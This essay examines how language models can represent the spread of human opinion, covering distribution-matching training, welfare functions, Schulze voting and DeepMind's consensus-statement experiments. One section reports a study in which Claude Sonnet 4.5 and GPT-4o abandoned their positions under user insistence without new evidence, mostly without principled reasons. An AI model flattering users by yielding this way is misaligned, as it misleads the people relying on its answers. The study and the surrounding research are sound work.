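Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Jo compared this with adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more concentrated without changing their order. The best single temperature for all questions gave a distance of 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the true shares in advance. About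 half of the original error therefore came from how concentrated the probabilities were.

The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The questions have no lettered options, and an answer can be several tokens long. Jo arranged the answers to each question as a tree that branches at each token, and trained the model to match the share of respondents on each branch. The loss gave extra weight to the first token, because that token determines which answers remain possible.

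To test the model, Jo generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared the groups' shares with the survey. Training reduced average total variation on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67, so about two thirds of the model's probability would still have to move to other answers to match the survey. The untrained model produced no answer that matched the survey on about 30 per cent of questions, and training reduced that to 20 per cent. Open-ended answers are evidently much harder to match than multiple-choice ones, at least for a model of this size.

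Jo also sorted a larger set of Pew questions into eight topics, trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The model improved in nearly every combination. The largest gains came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology and testing on the culture surrounding it. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. But if a single temperature can remove almost a quarter of the error without any information about the topics, part of the gain may come simply from teaching the model to spread out its answers, which training on any topic could do.

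The two versions had different side effects. Jo tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and reported results for 15 of them. Training on opinion questions made the model less accurate in almost all of these, possibly because it had learned to spread its probability over the answer letters even when only one is right. Training on *Family Feud* made it more accurate, but it also learned to stop after a few words, so it cut off about one in three short stories and told jokes without punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?"

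Larger models trained on more varied data may avoid some of this damage. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, individual preferences and random draws from numerical distributions. They trained on individual answers rather than on the share of each answer. If the answers are a random sample, the average loss is the same cross-entropy as before. They made only one pass through the data so that the models would learn the distribution instead of memorising the sample.

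Spectrum tuning starts from a pretrained model, before any tuning for chat. On all six test sets with human answers, the chat versions matched the spread of those answers less closely than the pretrained versions did, in each of three model families. On one of these sets, seven-option answers from the Habermas Machine study, the chat versions had divergences of 0.24 to 0.44, against 0.13 to 0.16 for the pretrained ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Spectrum tuning made little difference on that set. Across all the tests, which also included a synthetic one, it improved on the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The tuned models' general abilities stayed close to those of the pretrained models, and so were usually below those of the chat versions. A developer who wants both a good assistant and accurate shares of opinion may therefore need two models.

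### Right overall and wrong for each group

A model can match a population perfectly and still misrepresent everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers, A and B. In the first group, 80 per cent of people choose A, and in the second, 20 per cent do. The model has them the wrong way round:

| | People who choose A | Model's probability of A | Total variation |
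|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The errors cancel in the overall share because it is the average of the two groups' shares, weighted by group size. The case is hypothetical, but an evaluation that used only overall shares, as Jo's did, could not detect such errors. The loss in SubPOP could reveal them because it compares the model with each group separately. In this example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.6 × log 4, or about 0.83, for each group instead of zero.

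The same problem can recur inside any group that the researchers don't divide further. A model could be right about women and about Hispanic people but wrong about Hispanic women. Dividing the population more finely eventually leaves too few respondents in each group to measure the spread of opinion. In one Pew survey that Suh and colleagues cite, Muslims were 0.7 per cent of respondents and atheists 0.6 per cent, so the targets for these groups are already uncertain.

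A model succeeds by this measure if its answers match the shares of opinion in every group. The loss contains no utilities, so it doesn't measure how good the answers are for anyone. In the car-free streets example, a model with no error recommends broad expansion half the time. The shares would be the same whether the residents who want no change found that slightly annoying or intolerable. Similarly, only 30 per cent of people might choose exemptions even if nearly everyone could live with them. To calculate group welfare, researchers would have to add up people's ratings of every answer, not just their favourites, and then average the totals over the model's random choices.

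Matching the share of people who hold each opinion doesn't require predicting individuals' answers either, whereas a consensus system must predict them. In tests on another set of answers from the Habermas Machine study, the spectrum-tuned models predicted an individual participant's answer correctly only 21 to 24 per cent of the time.

### One user meets one answer

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object that users never see a chatbot's distribution of answers. Each user gets one answer, which depends on what that user has already said. Chatbots trained on human feedback tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Suppose half of all users support a policy, half oppose it, and the chatbot agrees with everyone. Its answers split 50–50, as the population does, but no user sees the opposing view.

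Checking each group separately wouldn't expose this failure. If the groups are supporters and opponents, the chatbot matches both perfectly. This case is the reverse of Wu and Bodhwani's example, in which the model gives each group mostly the other side's answer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that pluralism also requires a chatbot to acknowledge disagreement and to change its position only for good reasons. They wrote 198 two-turn conversations in which a user states a view and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73 per cent of them. Three annotators judged that only 18 per cent of its changes of position had a principled basis. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user in 81 per cent, and 11 per cent of its changes were principled. The study is small, its conversations are scripted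 to apply pressure, and both models are now old. Neither was trained to match the spread of opinion in a population, so the results show only that agreeableness could undo distributional alignment in conversation.

A defender can reply that the objection doesn't apply to the main use of these models, because a pollster piloting a survey looks at all the shares and never relies on a single draw. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves accept that methods based on the whole distribution remain necessary for what they measure.

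For chatbots, the case for reproducing the spread of opinion depends on what happens across many conversations. A view that 40 per cent of people hold reaches no one if the model always gives the majority's answer, but it reaches 40 per cent of the people who ask if the model samples in proportion and doesn't adjust to the user. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of differently trained generators preserves diversity over repeated use, which they consider particularly valuable in creative work. A single user who asks for many story ideas will see that variety.

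This reply is weaker for someone who asks once for advice on a serious matter, because that person gets one view chosen at random and may see no sign that others exist. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also warn that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over what a model does.

### Drawing a view or reporting the shares

A generator can avoid giving each user a randomly drawn opinion by describing the distribution of opinions instead of sampling from it. If users ask about car-free streets, a model that samples might generate the answer that the city should expand them broadly, while a model that describes the distribution would give every user all three positions and the share of residents who hold each. Anyone with access to the survey could check those figures.

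The two tasks require different abilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The models still gave badly wrong probabilities to heads and tails. The results were much closer when they wrote out the probabilities as text or produced a sequence of 30 flips.

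The researchers found the same gap when they asked models to represent groups' answers to opinion surveys and their interest in various books. GPT-4's average total variation was 0.23 when it stated the shares and 0.28 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers. It was 0.55 when they used its next-token probabilities, which is worse than the 0.36 from assuming all answers are equally common. Adjusting the temperature reduced the 0.55 to 0.27, so much of the error was again overconfidence. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the gap may have changed since. A simple alternative to retraining may be to have the model state the shares and let an ordinary random number generator draw the answers.

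Reporting shares also differs from Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to cover the reasonable views but not to say how common each is. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to include several perspectives in one response, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model to merge the views of several other models. The roadmap suggests adding the level of support for each view as one remedy for false balance, since a fringe position would then appear with its actual share.

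A report of the shares is not a consensus statement either, because it contains no proposal. The residents could all agree that the figures are accurate and still disagree about what the city should do.

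## Combining individual scores into a group choice

Even if a city knows exactly how its residents divide over car-free streets, it still has to decide what to build. A consensus system makes this kind of decision by applying a formula or a voting rule to the predicted individual scores. The calculation is short, but it determines how much one person has to gain to make up for another's loss.

### From the mean to the minimum

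Bakker and colleagues took their formulas from welfare economics. Let u₁ to uₙ be the utilities that n people get from a statement, where a higher number means a better result for that person. The welfare of the group is

W_α = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α is zero or more. At α = 0, W is the mean of the utilities, called utilitarian welfare. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the definition uses the limit as α approaches 1. That limit is the nth root of the product of the utilities, called Nash welfare. As α grows without bound, W approaches the lowest utility in the group, called egalitarian welfare.

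The table compares two statements for a group of two people. The first gives them utilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.6 each.

| α | Welfare function | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian (mean) | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Nash (root of the product) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Between Nash and egalitarian | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ∞ | Egalitarian (minimum) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

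The first statement wins on the mean, the two tie on Nash welfare, and the second wins for any larger α. Raising α lowers W unless everyone has the same utility, in which case W equals that utility.

α also sets how much a gain counts, depending on who receives it. A small gain for someone at utility u raises W in proportion to u^(−α). At α = 0, gains count equally. At α = 1, a gain for the person at 0.4 counts 2.25 times as much as the same gain for the person at 0.9, and at α = 2 it counts about five times as much.

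Bakker and colleagues justify the family with a theorem from the economist Hervé Moulin's textbook on fair division that any welfare function satisfying six reasonable conditions, such as treating everyone alike, has this form. The theorem narrows the choice to one number, α, but doesn't determine its value. To vary the welfare function during data collection, the researchers drew α at random from a log-normal distribution.

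### Five people and three responses

A group of five people is enough to show how the methods in the earlier sections differ. Suppose three of them support a policy and two oppose it. Response A firmly supports the policy, B firmly opposes it, and C is a compromise that both sides like nearly as much as their own position. Assume for now that the utilities are exact and are on the same scale for everyone.

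| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three supporters | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each of the two opponents | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

C wins under all three welfare functions, so a system with perfect individual scores would choose it whichever function the designers had picked.

Suppose instead that the comparisons are pooled and that people always choose the response they value more. The supporters rank A first, then C, then B, and the opponents rank them in reverse. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against each of the others, so its Borda score is 0.6. C wins 60 per cent against B and 40 per cent against A, so it scores 0.5. B scores 0.4. The pooled reward ranks responses by Borda score, so A wins. The labels record that the supporters prefer A to C, but not that the preference is slight.

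If people choose less reliably, the result changes. With the Bradley–Terry formula and a sharpness of η = 1, a supporter picks A over C only 55 per cent of the time, because the difference is just 0.2. An opponent, for whom the difference is 0.8, picks C over A 69 per cent of the time. The Borda scores become about 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.57 for C. C wins because how often people pick an option now partly reflects how strongly they prefer it.

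Noise helps less as η rises. In this example, A overtakes C when η passes about 9.7, where supporters pick A over C about 87 per cent of the time. More careful raters would therefore lead to a worse choice under the pooled reward.

A generator trained to match people's first choices would answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, and would never answer C, which is nobody's favourite. Average welfare would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, which is lower than if it always answered A. The opponents' expected utility would rise from 0 to 0.4, while the supporters' would fall from 1 to 0.6. If C didn't exist, this mixture would maximise Nash welfare, since p^0.6 · (1 − p)^0.4 is highest when p, the probability of A, is 0.6. But the expected utilities are averages over many answers, and any single answer gives somebody 0.

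The welfare functions agree with C at 0.8, but not if everyone values C at only 0.55. C's mean is then below A's 0.6, so utilitarian welfare selects A. Egalitarian welfare still selects C, because C's minimum is 0.55 and A's is 0. Nash welfare also selects C. Because A leaves two people with nothing, even a slight aversion to inequality (α above about 0.15) makes C the choice.

| Method | C worth 0.8 | C worth 0.55 |
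|---|---|---|
| Mean of individual utilities | C | A |
| Nash welfare | C | C |
| Minimum | C | C |
| Pooled reward, error-free choices | A | A |
| Pooled reward, noisy choices (η = 1) | C | A |
| Sampling by first choice | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% |

The pooled reward agrees with the mean in both columns when choices are noisy. When choices are error-free, it gives the same answer in both columns, because lowering C from 0.8 to 0.55 doesn't change anybody's ranking.

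### What the reward model's scores leave open

The example assumed that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues openly make this assumption for simplicity, treating preferences as "cardinal and comparable between participants". Cardinal means that the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful, and comparable means that different people's scores are on the same scale.

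The loss used to train the reward model doesn't guarantee that different people's scores are on a common scale. It depends only on differences between one person's scores, so the model could add a different constant to each person's scores and fit the training data equally well. The table shows how this can affect the choice between statements S and T in a group of two people. In the last two rows, the second person's scores are 4 points higher, which doesn't change the loss.

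| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| T | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| S, after the shift | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 20 | 4 |
| T, after the shift | 3 | 5.5 | 4.25 | 16.5 | 3 |

S has a mean 0.25 higher than T's both before and after the shift. T scores higher on the product and the minimum before the shift, and S scores higher on both after it. The minimum depends on who is worst off, and training a model only on each person's own comparisons provides no evidence about that.

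This follows from the form of the loss. Bakker and colleagues didn't measure it, and their model's constants may have been sensible. A single network scores everyone, so it probably gives similar constants to people who write similar opinions. But the loss doesn't correct a bad constant, which may be one reason the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference in their experiment.

The mean has a problem of its own. Suppose person i chooses between statements with sharpness ηᵢ, as in the Bradley–Terry formula above. The scores that best fit this person's choices are

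rᵢ = ηᵢ · uᵢ + cᵢ

When a system averages these scores, the constants don't affect the group's choice, but the multipliers weight each person's utility in proportion to ηᵢ. If one person chooses more consistently than another and so has twice the ηᵢ, their utility gets twice the weight, even if both have the same amount at stake. An average of Bradley–Terry scores is therefore utilitarian only if everyone is equally consistent.

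Each method of combining scores tolerates different errors. The next table shows which changes to the scores can alter the winning statement under each method, assuming all scores stay positive.

| Change | Mean | Product | Minimum | Rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to one person's scores | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiply one person's scores by a positive number | Yes | No | Yes | No |
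| Apply the same increasing curve to everyone's scores | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Multiplying scores requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Taking the minimum requires levels that are comparable across people, but the gaps between levels can be any size. Only a method based on rankings gives the same result under all three changes.

The Nash product requires positive scores, but a reward model can output negative ones. If a system makes them positive by replacing each score r with e^r, the product becomes e^(r₁ + … + rₙ), which is highest for the statement with the highest mean raw score. The "Nash" system then makes the same choices as one that averages the raw scores. A full description of the rule therefore includes how the scores are transformed as well as the name of the welfare function.

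There are ways to repair the scores, but each has a drawback. One is to rescale each person's scores so that their least favourite candidate gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. This removes the unknown constants and multipliers, but it gives a person who barely distinguishes between the candidates as much influence as one who cares deeply. It also makes the result depend on which bad candidates are included. If someone scores the only two statements at 2 and 3, the rescaled gap between them is 1. Adding an absurd candidate that the person scores at −7 shrinks that gap to 0.1.

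Another fix is to train the model to predict the seven-point agreement ratings instead of which of two ratings is higher. The scale's labels would give the scores fixed reference points, much as the quality thresholds of Fang and colleagues do. Comparing scores between people would then require assuming that everyone means the same thing by "agree". That assumption is doubtful too, but researchers can study how people use a rating scale.

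### Why the Habermas Machine counts rankings

The Habermas Machine's designers instead kept only the order of each person's scores. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues question the assumption that a system can weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's. They also worry that welfare functions reward participants who greatly exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

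The machine combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. According to *habermas machine*, it decides both the simulated elections and the real ones, in which participants rank four statements. Debian, a large free-software project, has used the method since 2003, and so does HABERMOLT, a website where AI agents deliberate for their users.

The method starts with head-to-head contests. If one statement beats every other by a majority, it wins. The difficulty comes when majorities go round in a circle, as they can even when every individual has a consistent ranking. Suppose seven people rank statements P, Q and R as follows:

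- Three people rank P first, then Q, then R.
- Two people rank Q first, then R, then P.
- Two people rank R first, then P, then Q.

P beats Q by 5 to 2, Q beats R by 5 to 2, and R beats P by 4 to 3. Whichever statement the system picks, there is another that most of the group prefers.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) resolves such circles by comparing chains of contests, called paths. A path's strength is the smallest number of winning votes in any of its contests. P loses to R directly, but P beats Q with 5 votes and Q beats R with 5 votes, so the path from P to R through Q has a strength of 5. The strongest path from R to P is the direct one, with a strength of 4. P therefore ranks above R. The table gives the full count.

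| Pair | Strongest path from first to second | Strongest path back |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P–Q, strength 5 | Q–R–P, strength 4 |
| P and R | P–Q–R, strength 5 | R–P, strength 4 |
| Q and R | Q–R, strength 5 | R–P–Q, strength 4 |

P wins, which in effect sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities. In a group of five ranking three statements, any such circle leaves at least two statements tied, so a system for small groups also needs a way to break ties.

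Schulze presents the method as a small change to an older rule that picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is mildest. In random simulations he cites, the two rules agreed almost 99 per cent of the time. The change matters mostly because it adds properties that the older rule lacks, one of which is important for language models.

### Copies of the same statement

A generator that writes 16 candidates is likely to produce some near-duplicates. Suppose four of seven people favour a compromise, three favour a hard line, and the generator produces two wordings of the compromise. If the system counted only first choices and the four split evenly between the wordings, the hard line would win with three votes to two for each wording. Under the Schulze method, each wording beats the hard line 4 to 3, so one of them wins.

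Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. Clones are candidates that appear next to each other in every voter's ranking, and a rule with this property neither helps nor hurts them for being numerous. In the 2024 study, Tessler and colleagues chose their rule partly to keep very similar statements from splitting the vote. The property also prevents clones from gaining an advantage, as they did in the earlier example of pooled rewards. Adding a clumsy paraphrase of B in that example gave B a higher Borda score than A, although 55 per cent of raters preferred A. Under the Schulze method, A still beats both versions of B by 55 to 45 and wins.

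Few rules achieve independence of clones without some other odd behaviour. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) notes that Ranked Pairs is the only other well-established rule that is both independent of clones and monotonic, meaning that moving a candidate up in someone's ranking can never make it lose.

The guarantee is for exact clones, though, and near-copies from a generator may not qualify. If a reward model scores one wording slightly above a rival statement and the other slightly below it, the rival falls between the two wordings in that person's ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe this problem for maximal lotteries, a rule that picks a response at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Copies that differ even slightly can affect that rule, although exact copies don't.

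### Exaggeration and other strategies

In the earlier five-person group, with C worth 0.55 to everyone, a system that averages utilities selects A, by 0.6 to 0.55. If one of A's two opponents falsely reports that C is worth 1, C's mean rises to 0.64 and C wins. One person can thus change the outcome without exceeding the scale, and on an open-ended scale one person could outweigh any number of others.

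This exaggeration achieves nothing with rankings, because the opponents already rank A last and A still beats C by 3 to 2. Each person's ranking contributes at most one vote to any head-to-head contest, however strongly they feel or claim to feel.

In these systems, the reward model predicts participants' scores from their written opinions. A participant who wanted to sway the group choice would have to exaggerate in writing, for example by claiming that they could never accept A, and hope that the model predicted a more extreme score. Even without dishonesty, people who write forcefully might get more extreme scores than people who write mildly and care at least as much about the outcome.

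Rankings can still give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the seven-person example, P wins, and the two people who rank Q first like P least. If both falsely rank R first and Q second, R beats both P and Q by 4 to 3. R then wins, which these two people prefer to P.

No rule would prevent this entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a rule uses rankings, involves no chance and can produce more than two outcomes, then either one fixed person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Eberl and Lederer prove a similar result for rules that output a complete ranking, which is relevant to a system that shows participants its top few statements. With four or more alternatives, no such rule can treat all voters alike, respect unanimity and also ensure that nobody can use a false ranking to bring the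 group's ranking closer to their true one. Eberl and Lederer found the proof by computer search and checked it with a second program.

The voters in the seven-person example needed to know how everyone else would vote. A participant in the Habermas Machine would also have to guess how a language model would turn their text into a ranking, which makes a precise strategy hard to plan. Tessler and colleagues (2026) nevertheless expect that some people could learn to manipulate the results through repeated use, even without understanding the system. They call for research on detecting insincere opinions. The experiments so far give little evidence about manipulation because the participants had no real political stakes.

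### What rankings discard

In the five-person group, A beats both alternatives by 3 to 2, so the Schulze method selects it. It would still select A if everyone valued C at 0.99, even though choosing A over C would then gain three people 0.01 each and lose two people 0.99 each. An individual reward model that had learned these values perfectly would not change the result, because the system discards them before the vote.

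The pooled reward produced the same result with error-free choices. Individual rankings show who prefers what, which a pooled reward can't, but they don't protect a minority when a majority agrees on its first choice. This is less of a problem when the majority is divided. With 16 candidates, three people who support a policy will often have three different favourites, and a compromise can then win. In the Habermas Machine's first drafts, the minority's average influence was about equal to its share of the group, so the rule doesn't seem to have let the majority decide every statement. However, that measurement reflects both what the generator wrote and how the system chose between the candidates.

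Turning predictions into rankings also hides how uncertain the predictions are. Suppose the reward model gives each of three people a 55 per cent chance of preferring statement D to statement E, and each of two others a 10 per cent chance. A system that uses each person's most likely ranking counts 3 votes to 2 for D. But the expected number of votes for D is 1.85 out of 5. If the model's errors are independent, D would win a real vote about 25 per cent of the time.

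Tessler and colleagues suggest taking such uncertainty into account, for example by considering a range of possible preferences for each person. A system could draw many sets of rankings from the predicted probabilities, run an election on each, and return the statement that wins most often. Each person would still get one vote in each election, and the score gaps would now serve as a measure of the model's confidence. But people whose views the model can't predict would still have less influence on the result.

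### Is agreement the same as welfare?

A welfare function takes numbers that measure how well off people are. The reward model predicts only how someone would compare statements after reading them. Whether it makes sense to use these predictions as measures of welfare depends on why the group wants a statement.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding up utilities. He argued in the 1950s that a fair judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In the five-person example, A would give the judge a 60 per cent chance of a utility of 1 and a 40 per cent chance of 0, while C would give 0.8 for certain. A rational judge would pick the option with the highest expected utility, and an option's expected utility is the same as the group's mean utility for it.

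Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles. A supporter who values C at 0.8 would be equally happy with C for certain or with a gamble that gives an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of B. The consensus systems all collect agreement ratings or rankings, not choices between gambles, and fit a model of how reliably people choose between statements. Averaging the results may be sensible, but Harsanyi's argument doesn't show that it is.

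The link to the philosopher John Rawls is looser still. Bakker and colleagues call the minimum "Rawlsian" because Rawls argued for making the worst-off as well off as possible. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he applies this principle to the basic institutions of a society and judges how well off people are by their rights, opportunities and income. In a consensus system, the lowest score belongs to whoever disagrees most. Suppose four tenants and a wealthy landlord discuss limits on rent, and the landlord objects most strongly. Maximising the minimum would give the landlord's objection priority over everything the tenants want, which is closer to a veto than to Rawls's concern for the poor.

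Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a problem for any measure based on what people say they want. People who have been deprived for a long time may lower their hopes to what seems possible. A tenant who has given up on repairs might agree with a statement that would require almost nothing of landlords. The reward model could predict this agreement perfectly, and the welfare function would count it as a good outcome for the tenant.

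Sen also proposed partial comparability, a way to reason when comparisons between people are possible but rough. The method is to ask how unequal people's units would have to be to change the answer. In the five-person example with C at 0.8, moving from A to C means the three supporters of A lose 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total, and the two opponents gain 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total. C remains better unless a supporter's unit is worth more than 2.67 times an opponent's. With C at 0.55, the supporters lose 1.35 in total and the opponents gain 1.1, so A is better, but the result reverses if an opponent's unit is worth 1.23 times a supporter's. The choice of C in the first case therefore withstands much larger errors in the scale than the choice of A in the second. A consensus system could run the same check on its scores and report when the winner depends on a precise comparison between people.

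In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to aligning AI systems with combined preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the sum of reported preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. An "agree" on a rating scale could mean that the rater thinks the statement is true, or thinks the policy would be good for the country, good for the rater, or a tolerable compromise. A reward model merges these meanings into one score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that a person may have no settled way to trade one value against another. The Schulze method lets voters rank two statements equally, but neither it nor a single score can record that someone finds them impossible to compare.

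Their alternative is for the people affected to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, based on the role it plays. Such standards would depend on reasons that people can state and challenge. But negotiations can fail, and the negotiators would then need a decision rule, which raises the same questions about majorities and intensity. The proposal also doesn't settle who counts as affected. A consensus system has the same problem. Its welfare function includes only the people who wrote an opinion, so five homeowners could fully endorse a statement that would make life worse for every renter in the town.

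These systems can reasonably measure agreement instead of welfare if their purpose is to speak for a group. Many of the statements begin with "We believe", and the relevant test is whether the members accept them. Tessler and colleagues describe the aim as common ground, meaning propositions that people accept for a discussion without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. This makes using the minimum score easier to defend, because it protects the person whom the statement would misrepresent most. The argument works for a statement that opens a discussion. But if a council then adopts the statement as policy, people have to live with its effects, and their agreement with the text is only indirect evidence of those effects.

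A more cautious system would act only on preferences that a group clearly shares. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) starts from the result that there is no general way to turn many people's preferences into a complete and rational set of preferences for society. It proposes that AI systems respect the partial ordering that remains, which covers the choices on which people generally agree. In the five-person group, every pair of responses splits the members 3 to 2, so this ordering does not favor any response. A consensus system could also report this lack of agreement. One form of common ground that Tessler and colleagues describe is a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which its members can use as the agenda for their next discussion.

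## What experiments with people show about each part

A consensus system may succeed because of its generator, its individual scores or the rule that combines them. Researchers can test a part's contribution by removing it and having people rate the statements that the rest of the system writes. DeepMind tested both of its systems this way, with British participants discussing British policy.

### Adding one part at a time

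Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in 746 groups, about half for training and half for evaluation. In their main evaluation, 530 people in groups of five gave opinions on questions that weren't in the training data. Four versions of the system then wrote two statements each per question, and participants rated how far they agreed with them:

- The original Chinchilla had only the prompt about a citizens' jury.
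- The same model also had three worked examples in its prompt.
- The fine-tuned generator wrote statements without any selection.
- The full system picked the best of 16 candidates by the mean of the predicted individual scores.

The researchers repeated this with 267 people in groups of four, on topics they had kept out of the training data altogether.

The table shows how much each added part raised agreement. The coefficient β comes from a regression that allows for differences between participants and between questions. A β of 0.40 means the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale are e^0.40, or about 1.5, times as high.

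| Part added | β, familiar topics | Increase in odds | β, new topics | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 0.05 | 5% | 0.17 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 | 49% | 0.35 | 42% |
| Reranking | 0.12 | 13% | 0.26 | 30% |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference. Reranking added less, though its effect is unlikely to be due to chance in either evaluation. It looks more useful on new topics, but the two estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. The worked examples had no reliable effect.

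Average agreement can rise even if the people who objected still object. Bakker and colleagues therefore looked separately at divided groups. Before writing an opinion, each participant rated a plain proposal, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". On about half the questions, the group had members on both sides, and the next table covers only those questions. A statement had unanimous support if everyone at least somewhat agreed with it.

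| Version | Statements less divisive than the proposal | Rounds with a unanimously supported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Prompt with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned generator with reranking | 65.6% | 40.8% |

Here reranking mattered more than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned generator's statements won unanimous support no more often than the prompted models' did, and reranking raised the rate by nine percentage points. The size of that gain is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly (26.8 to 36.9 per cent without reranking, 35.4 to 46.2 with it). Even the full system produced no unanimously supported statement in about 59 per cent of these rounds.

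The discussion of smoking at home suggests why the two measures differ. The fine-tuned generator's own statement proposed a ban on smoking in homes with children, and the four participants answered "neutral", "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". The reranked statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home. Two participants strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed, and the supporter of a total ban somewhat disagreed. Both statements are short and clear but take different positions, so a system has a basis for choosing the second only if it compares those positions with the group's opinions.

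Model size mattered less than might be expected. In a separate test with 224 people, a full system with 1.4 billion parameters beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model in about three quarters of comparisons. The small system had learned from data that the large one helped to produce, so the result doesn't show that a small model could do as well without a large one. The large full system beat the small one 59 per cent of the time, about the same advantage as reranking gave.

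Bakker and colleagues also compared the system's statements with the opinions of participants in groups of four. Participants preferred their favourite of three generated statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65 per cent of the time, and about 60 per cent on new topics. This is a weak test of the system as a mediator, because people had written those opinions to argue for their own views.

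### Better agreement or better writing

People may approve of a statement because it is well written. The reranked statements received more "excellent quality" ratings than the others, and Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred them. A reward model trained on agreement could learn to give high scores to clear, sensible prose because everyone likes it, and reranking would then help without using anybody's opinion.

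The strongest evidence against this is the earlier test in which people whose opinions the system left out agreed less with the statements but rated their quality about the same.

However, the test doesn't show how much of the benefit of reranking depends on individual scores. Like the accuracy tests of the reward model, it lacks a comparison with a pooled model that never saw the opinions. If such a model picked nearly as well from the same 16 candidates, most of the gain would come from picking better statements in general, and predicting each person's reaction would be harder to justify.

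The question is also open for the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues trained its reward model mainly on participants' rankings, but also to predict whether a participant would rate a statement's quality as high or low. This second objective may make the model's predictions more accurate, but it also means that the simulated election can favour good writing by design.

Quality ratings may partly reflect agreement, even though Bakker and colleagues told participants to judge the writing regardless of whether they agreed. The researchers also worry that confident or authoritative writers could gain influence over the result. Better prose is fine if it helps people see what they are agreeing to, but it is a problem if they accept a polished statement that they would reject in plainer words. An agreement rating can't distinguish these cases.

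### Three welfare functions and no reliable difference

In theory, utilitarian welfare (the mean rating), Nash welfare (the product of ratings) and egalitarian welfare (the lowest rating) can favour different statements. Bakker and colleagues tested whether they do in practice by having the full system select statements to maximise each one, then calculating all three from participants' actual ratings. The statements selected for each kind of welfare should have scored higher on it than those selected for the other two.

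None of the three showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison with a result distinguishable from chance, statements selected for the mean had a higher minimum rating than statements selected for the minimum, the opposite of what was expected.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising the mean already helps the least satisfied person, so the welfare functions tend to favour similar statements. Their main evaluation supports the first claim, since the full system, which used the mean, also beat every baseline on the lowest rating in the group.

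There are several other possible explanations. On about half the questions in the main evaluation, no two people in the group took opposing sides, which leaves little room for the functions to produce different rankings. The 16 candidates may also have taken similar positions. Finally, the reward model's training doesn't put different people's scores on a common scale (see the previous section), so the person with the lowest score may not be the least satisfied.

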